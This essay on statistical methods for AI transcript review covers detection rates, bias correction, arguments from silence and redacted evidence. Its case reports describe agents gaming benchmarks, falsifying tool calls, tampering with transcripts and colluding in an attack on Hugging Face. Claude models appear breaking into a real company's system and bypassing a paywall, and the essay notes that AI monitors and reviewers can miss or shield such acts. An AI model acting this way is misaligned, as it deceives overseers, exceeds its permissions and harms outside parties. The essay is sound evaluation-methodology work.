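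Averaging the reviewers' confidence scores removes stray errors by a single model, but it can also remove a real case that only one model caught. If a reviewer that flags nothing counts as zero, a case that one of three reviewers flags with a confidence of 10 averages 3.3, which is below the threshold. Averaging is reasonable for estimating how common cheating is, but an evaluator looking for a single serious act should read everything that any reviewer flagged.

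Much of the improvement in CAISI's transcript review system came from giving the AI reviewers more context. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, reviewers struggled to tell whether an agent had succeeded, and on hacking puzzles they flagged legitimate solutions as unintended ones. Adding the score and the intended solution made them significantly more reliable. CAISI also started with reviewers deliberately set to flag too much, which might include any internet search, because staff could discard false alarms later but would never see any case the reviewers missed.

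*The Harness Is the Model* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle banking requests, shows how missing context produces false alarms. The manual required the agent to tell some customers that a transfer "is under standard processing", and AI judges often labelled this wording as misleading. The study had to exclude those labels.

Successful cheating was rare on most of CAISI's benchmarks. On Cybench, CAISI found that GPT-5 had solved three challenges with flags or walkthroughs from the internet, and o3 had solved one. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair real software bugs, o3 copied from a newer version of the code in two of 498 tasks. In five others, o4-mini passed the tests with changes that would not have fixed the bug in general. CVE-Bench requires an attack through a specified vulnerability, but several models beat it by other means. GPT-4o, for example, sent a server endless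 random data until the server stopped responding. Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison guessed at a Cybench flag at least once, and none of the guesses was right.

People checked every successful case, so these counts should contain few false alarms. CAISI gives no detection rate and warns that its system may have missed cases, so the counts are lower limits. A zero for a model means only that the system found no cases.

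### Errors in METR's analysis

METR gave its AI reviewers a wider range of tasks in the Hugging Face investigation. Besides labelling passages, they wrote software, drew figures, reconstructed events and summarised their findings, often while managing sub-agents. For this work, METR used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

Some errors were unrelated to classifying behaviour. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early draft figure, and METR did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two collections of transcripts. An open-ended search for interesting phenomena produced many claims that did not hold up, though it also found real conflicts between agents. Statistical corrections cannot fix errors like these, so someone has to check the data and code behind a figure or trace a claim back to a transcript.

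The AI reviewers both flagged false cases and missed real ones. A search for agents that considered alerting humans returned ten hits, of which only three to six were genuine. METR thinks its search for falsified tool calls missed known cases mostly because the falsification was complicated and happened in background processes that were hard for the reviewer to follow. A classifier that sorted board messages by project could not reliably distinguish attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with logs, so METR merged the two categories and lost some detail.

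Reviewers also adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. For example, one reviewer failed to make clear that an agent was being deceptive when it attached an innocuous note to a malicious change in a Hugging Face repository. METR asked a second reviewer to look again, and its assessment was even further from METR's own. It suggested that the first reviewer may have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change and the repository's owner might have approved it too.

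This bias affects more than one anecdote. METR worries that the examples its AI reviewers selected give an overly charitable picture of the agents' deception, or make their coordination look more impressive than it was. One possible remedy is to have an AI reviewer assess the commands and outputs without the agent's reasoning, compare the result with an assessment of the full transcript, and have a person read the passages where the two differ. Better prompts helped METR somewhat, but it still believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

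The criterion an AI reviewer applies can change a result as much as the reviewer's mistakes can. METR's estimates of how many agents showed interest in transcript tampering ranged from about 20% to about 50%. The looser criteria, which produced the higher figure, also covered some other forms of tampering with the scorer. METR thinks the reviewer interpreted the stricter criterion quite narrowly and missed some agents. The gap may therefore come partly from reviewer error and partly from the difference in criteria, and METR has no measurement that separates the two.

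### Reviewing with a model under investigation

METR's main reviewer was GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 5% of the agents in the attack were instances of the same model, so the review could contain deliberate deception as well as errors. Sol had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was unwanted, and METR thought reading about so much collusion might make a reviewer more inclined to collude. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but was not confident it would have detected them.

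The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans is the most exposed to this problem, because an AI reviewer acting to protect the agents could have left out the worst examples. As a partial check, OpenAI researchers told METR that their own monitoring for severe deception had found nothing notable so far, but that work was unfinished and not independent of OpenAI.

A reviewer from another company would have removed the most direct conflict. Another OpenAI model might have helped less, because AI graders sometimes favour their own outputs or those of similar models, as Dubois and colleagues note. Nearly all the other agents were instances of OpenAI's internal research model, whose relationship to Sol is not public.

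Switching to another company's model would not have made the transcripts easier to understand, however. That model could still have lost track of a background process or accepted an agent's excuse, and it could also have refused to do the analysis. OpenAI's cybersecurity filters initially obstructed METR's analysis, and METR needed OpenAI to provide a version of Sol without them. Using an outside model would have required similar permission from its developer, and OpenAI would have had to let the model read confidential transcripts. An openly available model running on OpenAI's computers might have been a workable compromise, at least for rechecking a sample.

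Even with a second reviewer from another company, people would still have needed to read a random sample of the passages that neither reviewer flagged.

### Correcting the count

Two rates describe how well a reviewer recognises a behaviour. The detection rate, d, is the share of real cases that it flags. The false-alarm rate, a, is the share of harmless cases that it flags. If t is the true share of transcripts with the behaviour, the flagged share, f, consists of the real cases it catches and the harmless ones it flags by mistake:

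f = dt + a(1 − t).

The right-hand side equals a + (d − a)t. Subtracting a from both sides and dividing by d − a gives

t = (f − a) / (d − a).

The true share is the difference between the flagged share and the false-alarm rate, divided by the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for language models that act as judges.

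METR's search found falsified tool calls in 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or 7.4%. METR published neither rate, so the figures below show what the count would imply under different assumed rates.

| Detection rate | True share with no false alarms | With a 1% false-alarm rate | With a 2% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.2% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| 80% | 9.2% | 8.1% | 6.9% |
| 50% | 14.8% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
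| 20% | 36.9% | 33.6% | 29.9% |

If the reviewer detects 80% of cases and has a false-alarm rate of 2%, about 90 transcripts contain falsified calls. The reviewer catches 72 of them and wrongly flags 24 others, for a total of 96 flagged transcripts. If it detects only half the cases, with the same false-alarm rate, the true share rises to 11.2%, or about 146 transcripts. The column without false alarms may be closest to METR's situation, because METR counted transcripts with clear evidence after follow-up analysis. But AI agents also did most of that analysis, so the false-alarm rate may not be zero.

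A classifier's misses and false alarms can cancel out, leaving its overall count nearly right. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) examined add-on packages for AI agents and flagged 26.1% of them as vulnerable. In a labelled set of 200, its classifier caught 52 of 63 vulnerable packages and wrongly flagged 8 of 137 harmless ones. Correcting for these errors gives 26.5%. Applying the same error rates to METR's 7.4% would give a true share of only 2%. A false-alarm rate of almost 6% matters much more when the behaviour is rare than when a quarter of the cases are real, because false alarms then make up most of the flags.

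The formula requires a detection rate above the false-alarm rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the two are close, because dividing by their small difference magnifies errors. If the assumed false-alarm rate is higher than the flagged share, the formula gives an impossible negative estimate, which usually means that the rate came from the wrong kind of material or too small a sample. If a reviewer with no false alarms flags nothing, the estimate is zero whether the reviewer detects 90% of cases or 10%.

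### Measuring the two rates

People can measure both rates by labelling a random sample of transcripts without seeing the reviewer's answers. The sample has to be large if the behaviour is rare. If 7% of transcripts contain falsified calls, a random sample of 200 will include about 14 such transcripts. A reviewer that catches 11 of the 14 has an estimated detection rate of 79%, with an exact 95% confidence interval from about 49% to 95%.

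Evaluators can reduce the work by treating flagged and unflagged transcripts separately. METR could have had people read the cited passages in all 96 flagged transcripts to discard false alarms, then read a random sample of the roughly 1,200 unflagged ones. Finding three real cases in a sample of 100 would suggest about 36 missed cases, with an interval from about 7 to 103. Even this was not feasible for METR because the transcripts were so long. It could have sampled segments instead, but that would have given a detection rate for segments rather than whole transcripts.

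A low error rate per segment can become a high one per transcript. If a reviewer wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless segments, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 5% of harmless 50-segment transcripts. Repeated falsification is also easier to detect. A reviewer with a 50% chance of noticing each falsified call has an 88% chance of noticing at least one of three, again assuming independence.

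The labelled sample also has to resemble the material to which the evaluator applies the rates. Cases that someone has already found are often the easiest to find, so using them makes the detection rate look too high. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes this point about online content. When a labeller's errors depend on how risky an item looks, rates from a convenient sample make the correction inaccurate. The paper recommends drawing the labelled items by the same random procedure as the main sample and weighting them the same way.

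When real cases are scarce, an evaluator could insert a falsified tool call into copies of clean transcripts and count how many the reviewer flags. If it flags 40 of 50, the detection rate is 80%, with an interval from about 66% to 90%. Across that interval, with a false-alarm rate of 2%, METR's count would imply a true share between about 6.1% and 8.4%.

The false-alarm rate would need more care. Two false alarms in 100 clean transcripts give an estimate of 2%, with an interval from about 0.2% to 7%. With 80% detection, the true share could then be from 0.5% to 9%. For rare behaviour, checking every flag by hand is therefore better than estimating how many are false. The evaluator can then treat the false-alarm rate as zero for the confirmed cases and spend the remaining effort on measuring detection. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a method for including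 the uncertainty in both rates in the published interval, and for choosing the make-up of the labelled set to narrow that interval.

### Published error rates

Measurements of AI judges on agent transcripts vary widely. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) reports that on OpenAgentSafety, a set of safe and unsafe agent runs, an AI auditor flagged 81.5% of the unsafe runs and 11.8% of the safe ones. If only 1% of runs were unsafe, about one flag in 15 would be correct. The researchers also tested a cheaper version that called the auditor only when certain rules were triggered. After they tuned the rules and the prompt, its detection rate rose from 37.0% to 72.8% and its false alarm rate fell from 13.2% to 5.9%. Because these rates depend on the whole setup, a reader can't infer them from the model alone.

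The results are much worse for agents that wrongly claim to have completed a task. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared detectors on τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, by having each flag the 10% of runs it ranked most suspicious. The strongest AI judge, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, found 13% of the false claims (interval 8% to 17%). Picking runs at random would have found about 10%, so the judge was barely better than chance, if at all. Its detection rate was also so close to its false-alarm rate that the correction formula would have been almost useless.

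A much simpler statistical model, which scored runs by the words in them, found 72% of the false claims in the same test, but half of its flags were wrong. It learns from labelled runs, so it may do worse on claims unlike those in its training data. Each method caught some cases that the other missed, so evaluators should probably run a simple detector alongside the AI reviewer when the kind of failure is familiar and well labelled.

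*Catching One in Five* (2026) studied deployed agents that handle customers' transactions over several turns, and found that an AI judge caught only about a fifth of the defects that human reviewers identified. The paper argues that evaluators should use a judge's measured miss rate to correct their published results, because readers given the two numbers separately may not combine them. It also cites a 2025 benchmark of AI judges on web-browsing runs, by Lù and colleagues, in which no judge was best everywhere.

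Even when AI judges agree well with a human, their estimates of how often a behaviour occurs can remain uncertain. *The Harness Is the Model* used two judges from different model families to label more than 3,000 banking conversations. Their kappas with a human checker were 0.81 and 0.92 on whether the agent had denied an action it had taken. Among the 287 conversations in which the agent broke a rule, both judges found such a denial in 26.1%, while the more liberal judge found one in 41.3%. Both figures show that the behaviour was common, but its exact rate depends on the choice of judge.

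### When the behaviour is new

A detection rate describes how a particular reviewer, with a particular prompt, performed on its test cases. Dubois and colleagues recommend retesting the entire setup after any change to the reviewer's model, because a new model may interpret the same rubric differently. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that when the model under review changes, an evaluator who reuses old error rates assumes that the reviewer will make the same errors on the new model's output. That would be a poor assumption if the new model hid its actions better or gave more persuasive excuses.

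Planted cases have the same limitation, because evaluators can plant only behaviour they have thought of. METR's early search for deception missed the falsified tool calls. If METR had tested that search with planted lies and misleading commit messages, it might have measured a high detection rate. The rate for falsified tool calls could still have been close to zero, and METR would have had no reason to measure it.

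## What "we found no other cases" can show

An evaluator who searches her transcripts for some kind of misconduct and finds none knows only that the search was silent. To conclude that the misconduct never happened, she needs what historians call an argument from silence, an inference from the lack of any record of an event to the claim that it did not occur. The argument works if a real event would very probably have left something for the search to find. For transcripts, that requires four premises:

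1. The act would have left a record.
2. The record was in the searched set, the collection of transcripts to which the evaluator applied the search.
3. The search would have flagged the record.
4. A reader would have recognised the flagged passage as a real case.

If any premise fails, the search finds no cases whether or not the act occurred. A strong premise does not make up for a weak one, because even an excellent AI reviewer cannot flag a transcript it never received.

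The premises are also stronger for some acts than for others. In its March review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low. It added that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This inference is reasonable, since victims or journalists would probably notice a major incident within weeks. Smaller acts can go unnoticed for much longer. An early version of the same model had broken into a stranger's system in January, and nobody knew about it when METR published its review. The break-in happened during a test, so it does not contradict METR's point about public use, but acts in public can escape notice too. Infosecurity Magazine reports that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's left about 18,000 posts on a little-known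 German wiki before independent researchers worked out what was happening.

### Anthropic's two searches

In July Anthropic reported three incidents after reviewing 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. A fourth incident came to light in August. Anthropic had not explicitly said there were no others, but many readers would have inferred it from the size of the search.

The second premise failed. Anthropic had searched the runs in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and the January run was in a batch it had left out. The run's detailed record showed that Claude had accidentally made its target unreachable, tried eight times to abandon the task, found a password in a file on a stranger's machine and used it to become an administrator. Anthropic found the incident once it scanned the omitted batch, so the other three premises held in this case.

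Infosecurity Magazine reported instead that the search of the 141,000 transcripts had missed the fourth case. If so, the search covered the transcript but failed to flag it, and the remedy would be a better search rather than a larger set. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* describes a separate batch of transcripts, which fits Anthropic's account better. Anthropic leaves some room for confusion by blaming an "agentic search", in which an AI agent decides how to look through the material. If the agent also decides which transcripts to open, the searched set may be smaller than the evaluator thinks.

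The incidents happened because Anthropic and Irregular were wrong about which test machines could reach the internet, so it was also risky to choose the set by what staff believed about internet access. A set based on similar beliefs will tend to leave out the runs staff are still wrong about, which are the most likely to contain an unknown incident.

Anthropic's wider search largely removed this problem. It covered about 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as the first search. These included everything from the company's Frontier Red Team, many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, training environments and subagent logs. A first stage scanned the text for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) to Claude for review. Because this stage selected transcripts by their contents, a mistaken belief about one environment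 could no longer exclude a whole batch. The search still covered only "many" of the non-cybersecurity evaluations, not all of them.

The wider search gave less support to the third premise. The first stage is probably reliable for this kind of incident, because an agent can hardly attack an outside system without that system's address appearing in the transcript. The second stage is more doubtful, because it relied on one Claude model to judge another's conduct. Anthropic gives no detection rate for this stage, but its tests of a separate monitor suggest how it could fail. That monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 incident when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when researchers removed the reasoning. It did catch the incident with the internal research model, but probably only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it. The search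 might therefore have missed a model that attacked a real company without realising it.

The wider search found all four known incidents again, including the one with Mythos 5. This is some evidence that it worked, but four out of four is compatible with a detection rate as low as about 40%, the lower end of the exact 95% interval. The detection rate for unknown incidents could be even lower, because Anthropic had already identified all four when it ran the search and may have written the instructions with them in mind.

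Anthropic has most confidence in its AI graders when it compares their results across two conditions, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient affects both. A search that finds nothing offers no such comparison, so the result would not show whether the AI reviewer's threshold for a serious case was too high.

The fourth premise, recognition, was harder to meet in these incidents than it might seem. Opus 4.7 was instructed to attack a fictional company but attacked a real one with almost the same name. Someone skimming the transcript would have thought it was attacking the intended company.

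### The severity limit

Anthropic concluded that the search had found "no other cases of similar or worse severity". There could still have been any number of milder cases. SecurityWeek kept the qualification, while Infosecurity Magazine reported that Anthropic had found no additional cases.

The difference mattered soon afterwards, when *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization* (Curi and Isenstadt, 2026) reported a further case on 25 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic's Claude accessed Georgia state vote count information behind paywall, Axios reports*, an Anthropic spokesperson said that during a training run Claude had obtained aggregate vote counts from data that the state sells to the public, and had not touched the voter registration system. Earlier that month, Anthropic had said that it had found several cases of Claude getting around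 a fee or an access token to reach data, some of them on government websites. The Georgia secretary of state's office disputes part of this, saying in Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude AI Reached Georgia's Election Data* (2026) that the information was available for free.

The Georgia case is consistent with what Anthropic wrote in September, because reading paid-for vote totals is much less serious than breaking into a company's database. The case would contradict the version without the severity limit if the run took place before the search and was among the runs searched, but neither is clear. It is also unclear whether the search flagged the run and Anthropic judged it too minor to mention.

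### How far silence should lower a suspicion

The four premises are rarely certain, so the evaluator should ask how probable each one is. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the act left a record, a 95% chance that the record was in the searched set, an 80% chance that the search would flag it and a 90% chance that a reader would recognise it. Each figure assumes that the earlier premises hold. The chance that the whole process finds a real case is then

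s = 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90 ≈ 0.62.

The process therefore misses 38% of real cases.

Now suppose that before the search the evaluator thought there was a 30% chance that a case existed. In 1,000 such situations, about 300 would contain a case. The search would find 185 of these and miss 115. The other 700 would contain no case, and the search would be silent in all of them, assuming that readers discard any false alarms. Of the 815 silent searches, 115 would conceal a case, which is 14%. The evaluator's suspicion should therefore fall from 30% to 14%. In general, if the prior probability is π, the probability after a silent search is

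π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)].

| Chance of a case before the search | After silence, if s = 30% | After silence, if s = 62% | After silence, if s = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 4% | 1% |
| 30% | 23% | 14% | 4% |
| 60% | 51% | 37% | 13% |

The starting probability matters about as much as the quality of the search. An evaluator who has just found three incidents with a common cause should think a fourth fairly likely, because the same cause may have operated elsewhere. If she puts the chance at 60%, finding nothing in the rest of the search lowers it to 37%. Anthropic was in roughly this position in July, when it knew that one partner's environments had produced three incidents within a few months.

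Searching the same transcripts again has limited value. Suppose the evaluator starts from a 30% chance that a case exists, and her first search finds nothing, which lowers the chance to 14%. If a second search of equal quality, whose misses are unrelated to those of the first, also finds nothing, the chance falls to about 8%. More such searches could not lower it below about 6%, because 14.5% of real cases either left no record or left one outside the set. To go lower, she would need new records, such as network logs or transcripts from another team.

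The four probabilities are usually estimates, and people may disagree about them, but the calculation shows which disagreements matter. If the chance that the record was in the searched set is 50% rather than 95%, finding no other cases lowers a 30% suspicion only to about 22%. This was the figure that mattered most, and anyone who had asked in July how Anthropic knew which runs had internet access would have been questioning it.

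### Zero cases in a random sample

So far the question has been whether any case exists. Evaluators often want to know instead how common a behaviour could be if a random sample contains no examples of it. Let p be the true share of runs with the behaviour and n the number of runs in the sample. If the runs are independent and the reviewer misses nothing, the chance of seeing no cases is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

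The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance is 5%. Any higher rate would produce an empty sample less than one time in twenty. For small p, solving the equation gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, and since −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, the limit is about 3/n. (A two-sided interval gives about 3.7/n.)

For 1,300 runs, roughly the number in METR's Hugging Face dataset, the upper limit on the rate is 0.23%, which would still allow 2,300 cases in a million runs. This limit applies only to a random sample, and METR's transcripts were not a random sample of OpenAI's runs.

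If the reviewer detects only a share d of real cases, the share of runs that it flags is pd, and the limit on p becomes

3 / (n × d).

If a search detects 50% of cases, finding none in 1,300 runs puts the upper limit on the behaviour's rate at 0.46%. If it detects only 1%, which is quite possible for behaviour the search wasn't designed to find, the limit is 23%, and the evaluator has learned very little from reading 1,300 transcripts.

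The formula also assumes that each run is a separate chance for the behaviour to appear. The four runs in the Opus 4.7 incident were all attempts at the same evaluation, and all attacked the same real company. If 1,300 runs consist of ten attempts at each of 130 tasks, and the behaviour depends entirely on the task, the evaluator effectively has 130 observations and her limit rises tenfold, to 2.3%.

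Runs in which the behaviour was impossible should not count. Dividing 3 by 481 million gives a limit of less than one case per 100 million transcripts, but that figure would be meaningless because most of those transcripts probably came from runs with no route to an outside system. The useful denominator is the number of runs in which Claude had an open connection and some reason to use it, which Anthropic does not give.

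Random sampling would have been an impractical way to check the first stage of Anthropic's search, which set aside about 472 million transcripts. If people had read 3,000 of these at random and found no incident, the upper limit on the share with an incident would have been 0.1%, or about 470,000 transcripts. Lowering that limit to 100 transcripts would have required reading about 14 million. For events this rare, it makes more sense to test the first stage with planted cases.

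### Estimating unseen cases from two searches

When searches do find cases, a second search can help estimate how many both have missed. Suppose one search of a set of transcripts finds 12 real cases, another search of the same set finds 10, and 6 of the cases are on both lists. The first search found 6 of the second search's 10 cases, which suggests that it detects about 60% of all cases. If its 12 cases are 60% of the total, the total is about 20. The two lists contain 16 different cases, so about 4 remain unseen. With n₁ and n₂ cases on the two lists and m on both, the estimate is

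N ≈ n₁n₂ / m.

Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many animals there are. They catch, mark and release some, then see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. With numbers this small, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from 16, the number already found, to about 25.

The method assumes that the searches are independent, meaning that a case found by one search is as likely as any other case to be found by the second. Usually, though, some cases are easy for both to find. Suppose there are 10 obvious cases, each of which either search has an 80% chance of finding, and 20 obscure ones with a 10% chance. Each search will find about 10 cases, and between six and seven will be on both lists. The estimated total is about 15, half the true number. The lists overlap mainly because both searches find the obvious cases, but the evaluator takes the overlap as evidence that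 the searches were thorough. Two AI reviewers built on the same model, or given the same rubric, are likely to produce this error.

Searches with opposite weaknesses produce the reverse error. The monitor that Anthropic tested largely missed the Mythos 5 incident when it could read the reasoning, but probably needed the reasoning to catch the internal research model. Searches with and without the reasoning might therefore find quite different cases. Together they would miss fewer cases than two similar searches, but their small overlap would make the estimated total too high. An evaluator who mainly wants to find cases should choose searches that differ in this way and treat the estimated total as a rough upper limit.

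False alarms inflate the estimate too, because two searches rarely turn up the same false case. If 3 of the 12 cases on one list and 2 of the 10 on the other were false, and none of the false cases appeared on both lists, the corrected total would be 9 × 8 / 6 = 12 instead of 20. People therefore need to check both lists before applying the formula.

More checking cannot reveal cases outside the set that both searches covered. Anthropic's searches show how badly the method can go wrong. The first found three incidents and the wider one found four, with three in common, so the formula gives 3 × 4 / 3 = 4 incidents, with none unseen. But the numbers are tiny, and the first search never covered the fourth incident. Anthropic also knew about all four before the second search began, so that search was not an independent attempt to find them.

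METR could do better, because its agreement with Anthropic gives it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. If METR designed its own search and ran it on an agreed set of transcripts before seeing which ones Anthropic had flagged, the two organisations could compare the cases they found. Milder cases would be particularly useful, since there may be enough of them for the overlap to be meaningful.

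### The complaint about "we cannot rule out"

Evaluators often add that they cannot rule out further cases. METR, for example, could not rule out that some Hugging Face agents had falsified their transcripts in subtler ways than it saw. A critic could object that this caveat fits every finding, because no search is perfect. An evaluator who spent an afternoon on ten transcripts could write it as truthfully as one who spent a year on ten million. Readers can't learn from the caveat alone how likely further cases are, while the evaluator is protected if some turn up.

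The objection is right about the phrase on its own, but a little too sweeping. An evaluator who names a specific possibility usually implies that it is worth worrying about. For example, METR had doubts about the message board because agents had obtained administrator permissions, and readers can weigh that reason for themselves.

A stated bound answers the objection more fully. Suppose one evaluator finds no cases in 100 random runs with a 50% detection rate, and another finds none in 10,000 with a 90% rate. Neither can rule out the behaviour, but the first can say that it occurs in at most about 6% of runs, and the second in at most about 0.03%. Unlike "we found no other cases", either bound could turn out to be false. If later work found the behaviour in 2% of comparable runs, the second evaluator would have to explain what went wrong.

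Such numbers are only as good as the detection rate behind them, and a guessed rate can make a vague statement look precise. The best way to address this is to make the bound conditional. An evaluator who writes "at most 0.5% of runs, if the search catches at least half of real cases" claims no more than they know, and a reader who doubts the 50% can substitute another figure. Anthropic's severity limit was a different kind of bound. Readers could use it to tell which later discoveries would contradict the company, but not to estimate how many serious cases the search could have missed. For that, Anthropic would have needed to publish a detection rate for serious cases that it had not already found.

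## Evidence that readers are not allowed to see

Evaluators who know how much their records miss may not be free to publish the evidence. In the Hugging Face case, for example, OpenAI redacted METR's reasons for lowering its raw estimate of the activity lost in container resets, so readers cannot check the reasoning behind the lower figure.

METR saw those reasons but could not share them. It could not get some other evidence at all, because it could not run experiments on the research model that OpenAI had deactivated. Even a reader who trusts METR completely should be no surer of the agents' motives than METR is. Where METR did see the evidence, it may have good grounds for confidence, but the reader's confidence also depends on how much she trusts METR. If she thinks METR interprets such evidence correctly four times out of five, she should give its conclusion roughly an 80% chance of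 being right, however sure METR sounds.

Sometimes the evaluator and the developer agree in advance to leave a question out. The published report then contains no evidence on that question, and readers may mistake the omission for good news.

### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded earlier incidents during training and the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. METR did not investigate how serious the later activity was, and someone who read only its report might think the episode ended when Hugging Face cut off the agents' access.

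The seven agreed questions covered the agents' conduct, including how they worked together, justified the attack and tampered with transcripts, but not OpenAI's planned fixes. METR did not see OpenAI's report on the incident before publication, and checking the report's claims was out of scope. Because OpenAI drew on METR's work for the report, readers could easily assume that METR had confirmed it.

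A narrow scope can hide more than a redaction can, because readers can often see that something was removed but can't see a gap where a question was never asked. OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR could describe the scope and main terms of the work, so readers can at least see where the investigation stopped.

To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI let METR publish only thirty excerpts of raw chain of thought, although METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR paraphrased other passages in curly brackets and marked where it was unsure what the agent had meant. A paraphrase can show that an agent discussed a plan, but it is weaker evidence that the agent knew the plan was wrong, which can depend on a single word. OpenAI also withheld figures on the length of the transcripts, so outsiders can only guess what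 share of the material three people could have read.

### The dispute over METR's independence

OpenAI's influence went beyond redactions. It also commented on the draft, and METR responded by making corrections and changing the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. METR said in a footnote that its work relies on good relationships with developers, and that it was aware its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. This concern affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but METR stands by its substantive claims.

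Some readers refused to call the result independent. They objected that OpenAI had set the scope, could remove non-public information and could decline to invite METR next time. They thought OpenAI got credit for an outside investigation without the exposure of a real one. They wanted something closer to an air accident investigation, in which investigators do not need the airline's permission.

METR argues that the exercise sets "an excellent precedent". OpenAI brought in outsiders while its own investigation was still running, gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and invited them back with fuller data after they criticised the gaps. Without this access, the public would have had to rely on accounts from the two companies involved.

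METR compares its investigation with having no outside investigation, while the critics compare it with a compulsory one. The critics are right that these terms would not count as independent in aviation, but their objection affects some of METR's claims more than others. Tone and emphasis were the most exposed to pressure, since METR admits editing them and no record could prove them wrong. The factual claims about what the agents did were less exposed, because a later investigator with the same transcripts could contradict them. Readers therefore have more reason to discount METR's praise of OpenAI's cooperation than its account of the attack.

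METR has also published conclusions that developers would not have welcomed. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk of catastrophe was very low. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR relies on donations and accepts no payment from the companies, though they give it access and free use of their models. This record makes it unlikely that METR simply writes what developers want, but readers cannot see whether it softened or dropped any criticisms.

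### What a redaction summary statement covers

METR begins its reports with a redaction summary statement, a short notice of whether the developer removed anything important. In the Hugging Face report, METR wrote that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted in the text. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a pilot assessment of misalignment risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In it, METR gave the same assurance for all four companies in one sentence.

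Without a statement about redactions, readers could not distinguish a complete report from one with unmarked cuts. The statement is useful only if the developer cannot redact it. For its November work on Anthropic, METR had the right to disclose whether the company had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

The assurance covers only information that was important to METR's conclusions, so a fact that bore on some other question could be removed without a mention. Readers also have to trust METR's judgment of what is important, and they cannot learn from the assurance how much was removed. METR gave a similar assurance in its assessment of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, saying that it had described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Yet Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative,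 a far larger loss than in the Hugging Face report.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) sets a higher standard. Ajeya Cotra, who was one of the three investigators at OpenAI, wrote it in a personal capacity. She accepts that outside scientists will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks they should not have to trust evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions. Unlike a redaction statement, published evidence lets outsiders reach their own conclusions. It also lets them tell which evaluators are competent, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

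Cotra thinks the Hugging Face report came fairly close to this standard, and that a careful reader's interpretation of it is "about as good as mine". This seems generous, because METR published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code, and no outsider can open a transcript to check whether an AI reviewer played down an agent's deception. Even so, the report gave readers a lot of material they could use to argue with METR.

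### The redactions in METR's work on Anthropic

METR's lightweight review of 20 October, on misalignment in high-stakes settings, rested solely on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, so the reviewers could not see anything that Anthropic's staff had left out of it. METR knew far more for the November assessment, when it had internal data and staff interviews, but it could publish only part of what it knew.

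METR was free to share its main conclusions. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but considered that figure very uncertain too.

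Readers have some evidence for the first estimate. Anthropic's own benchmark index shows a speed-up of 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, points out that the acceleration shows only if one counts unreleased models. According to thezvi, someone looking only at released models could still argue that the pace was unchanged apart from a single jump with Mythos. Much of the support for METR's conclusion therefore comes from the results for unreleased models, which METR was able to use in its published estimate.

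METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this view. According to thezvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so readers have little they could use to reach a firmer conclusion.

According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Outsiders can help most with ambiguous evidence, because they may think of an interpretation that the insiders missed, so readers lose more by relying on METR's summary than they would if the evidence were clear. Infobae reports that METR conceded that it had not made the evidence transparent and that the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than was ideal.

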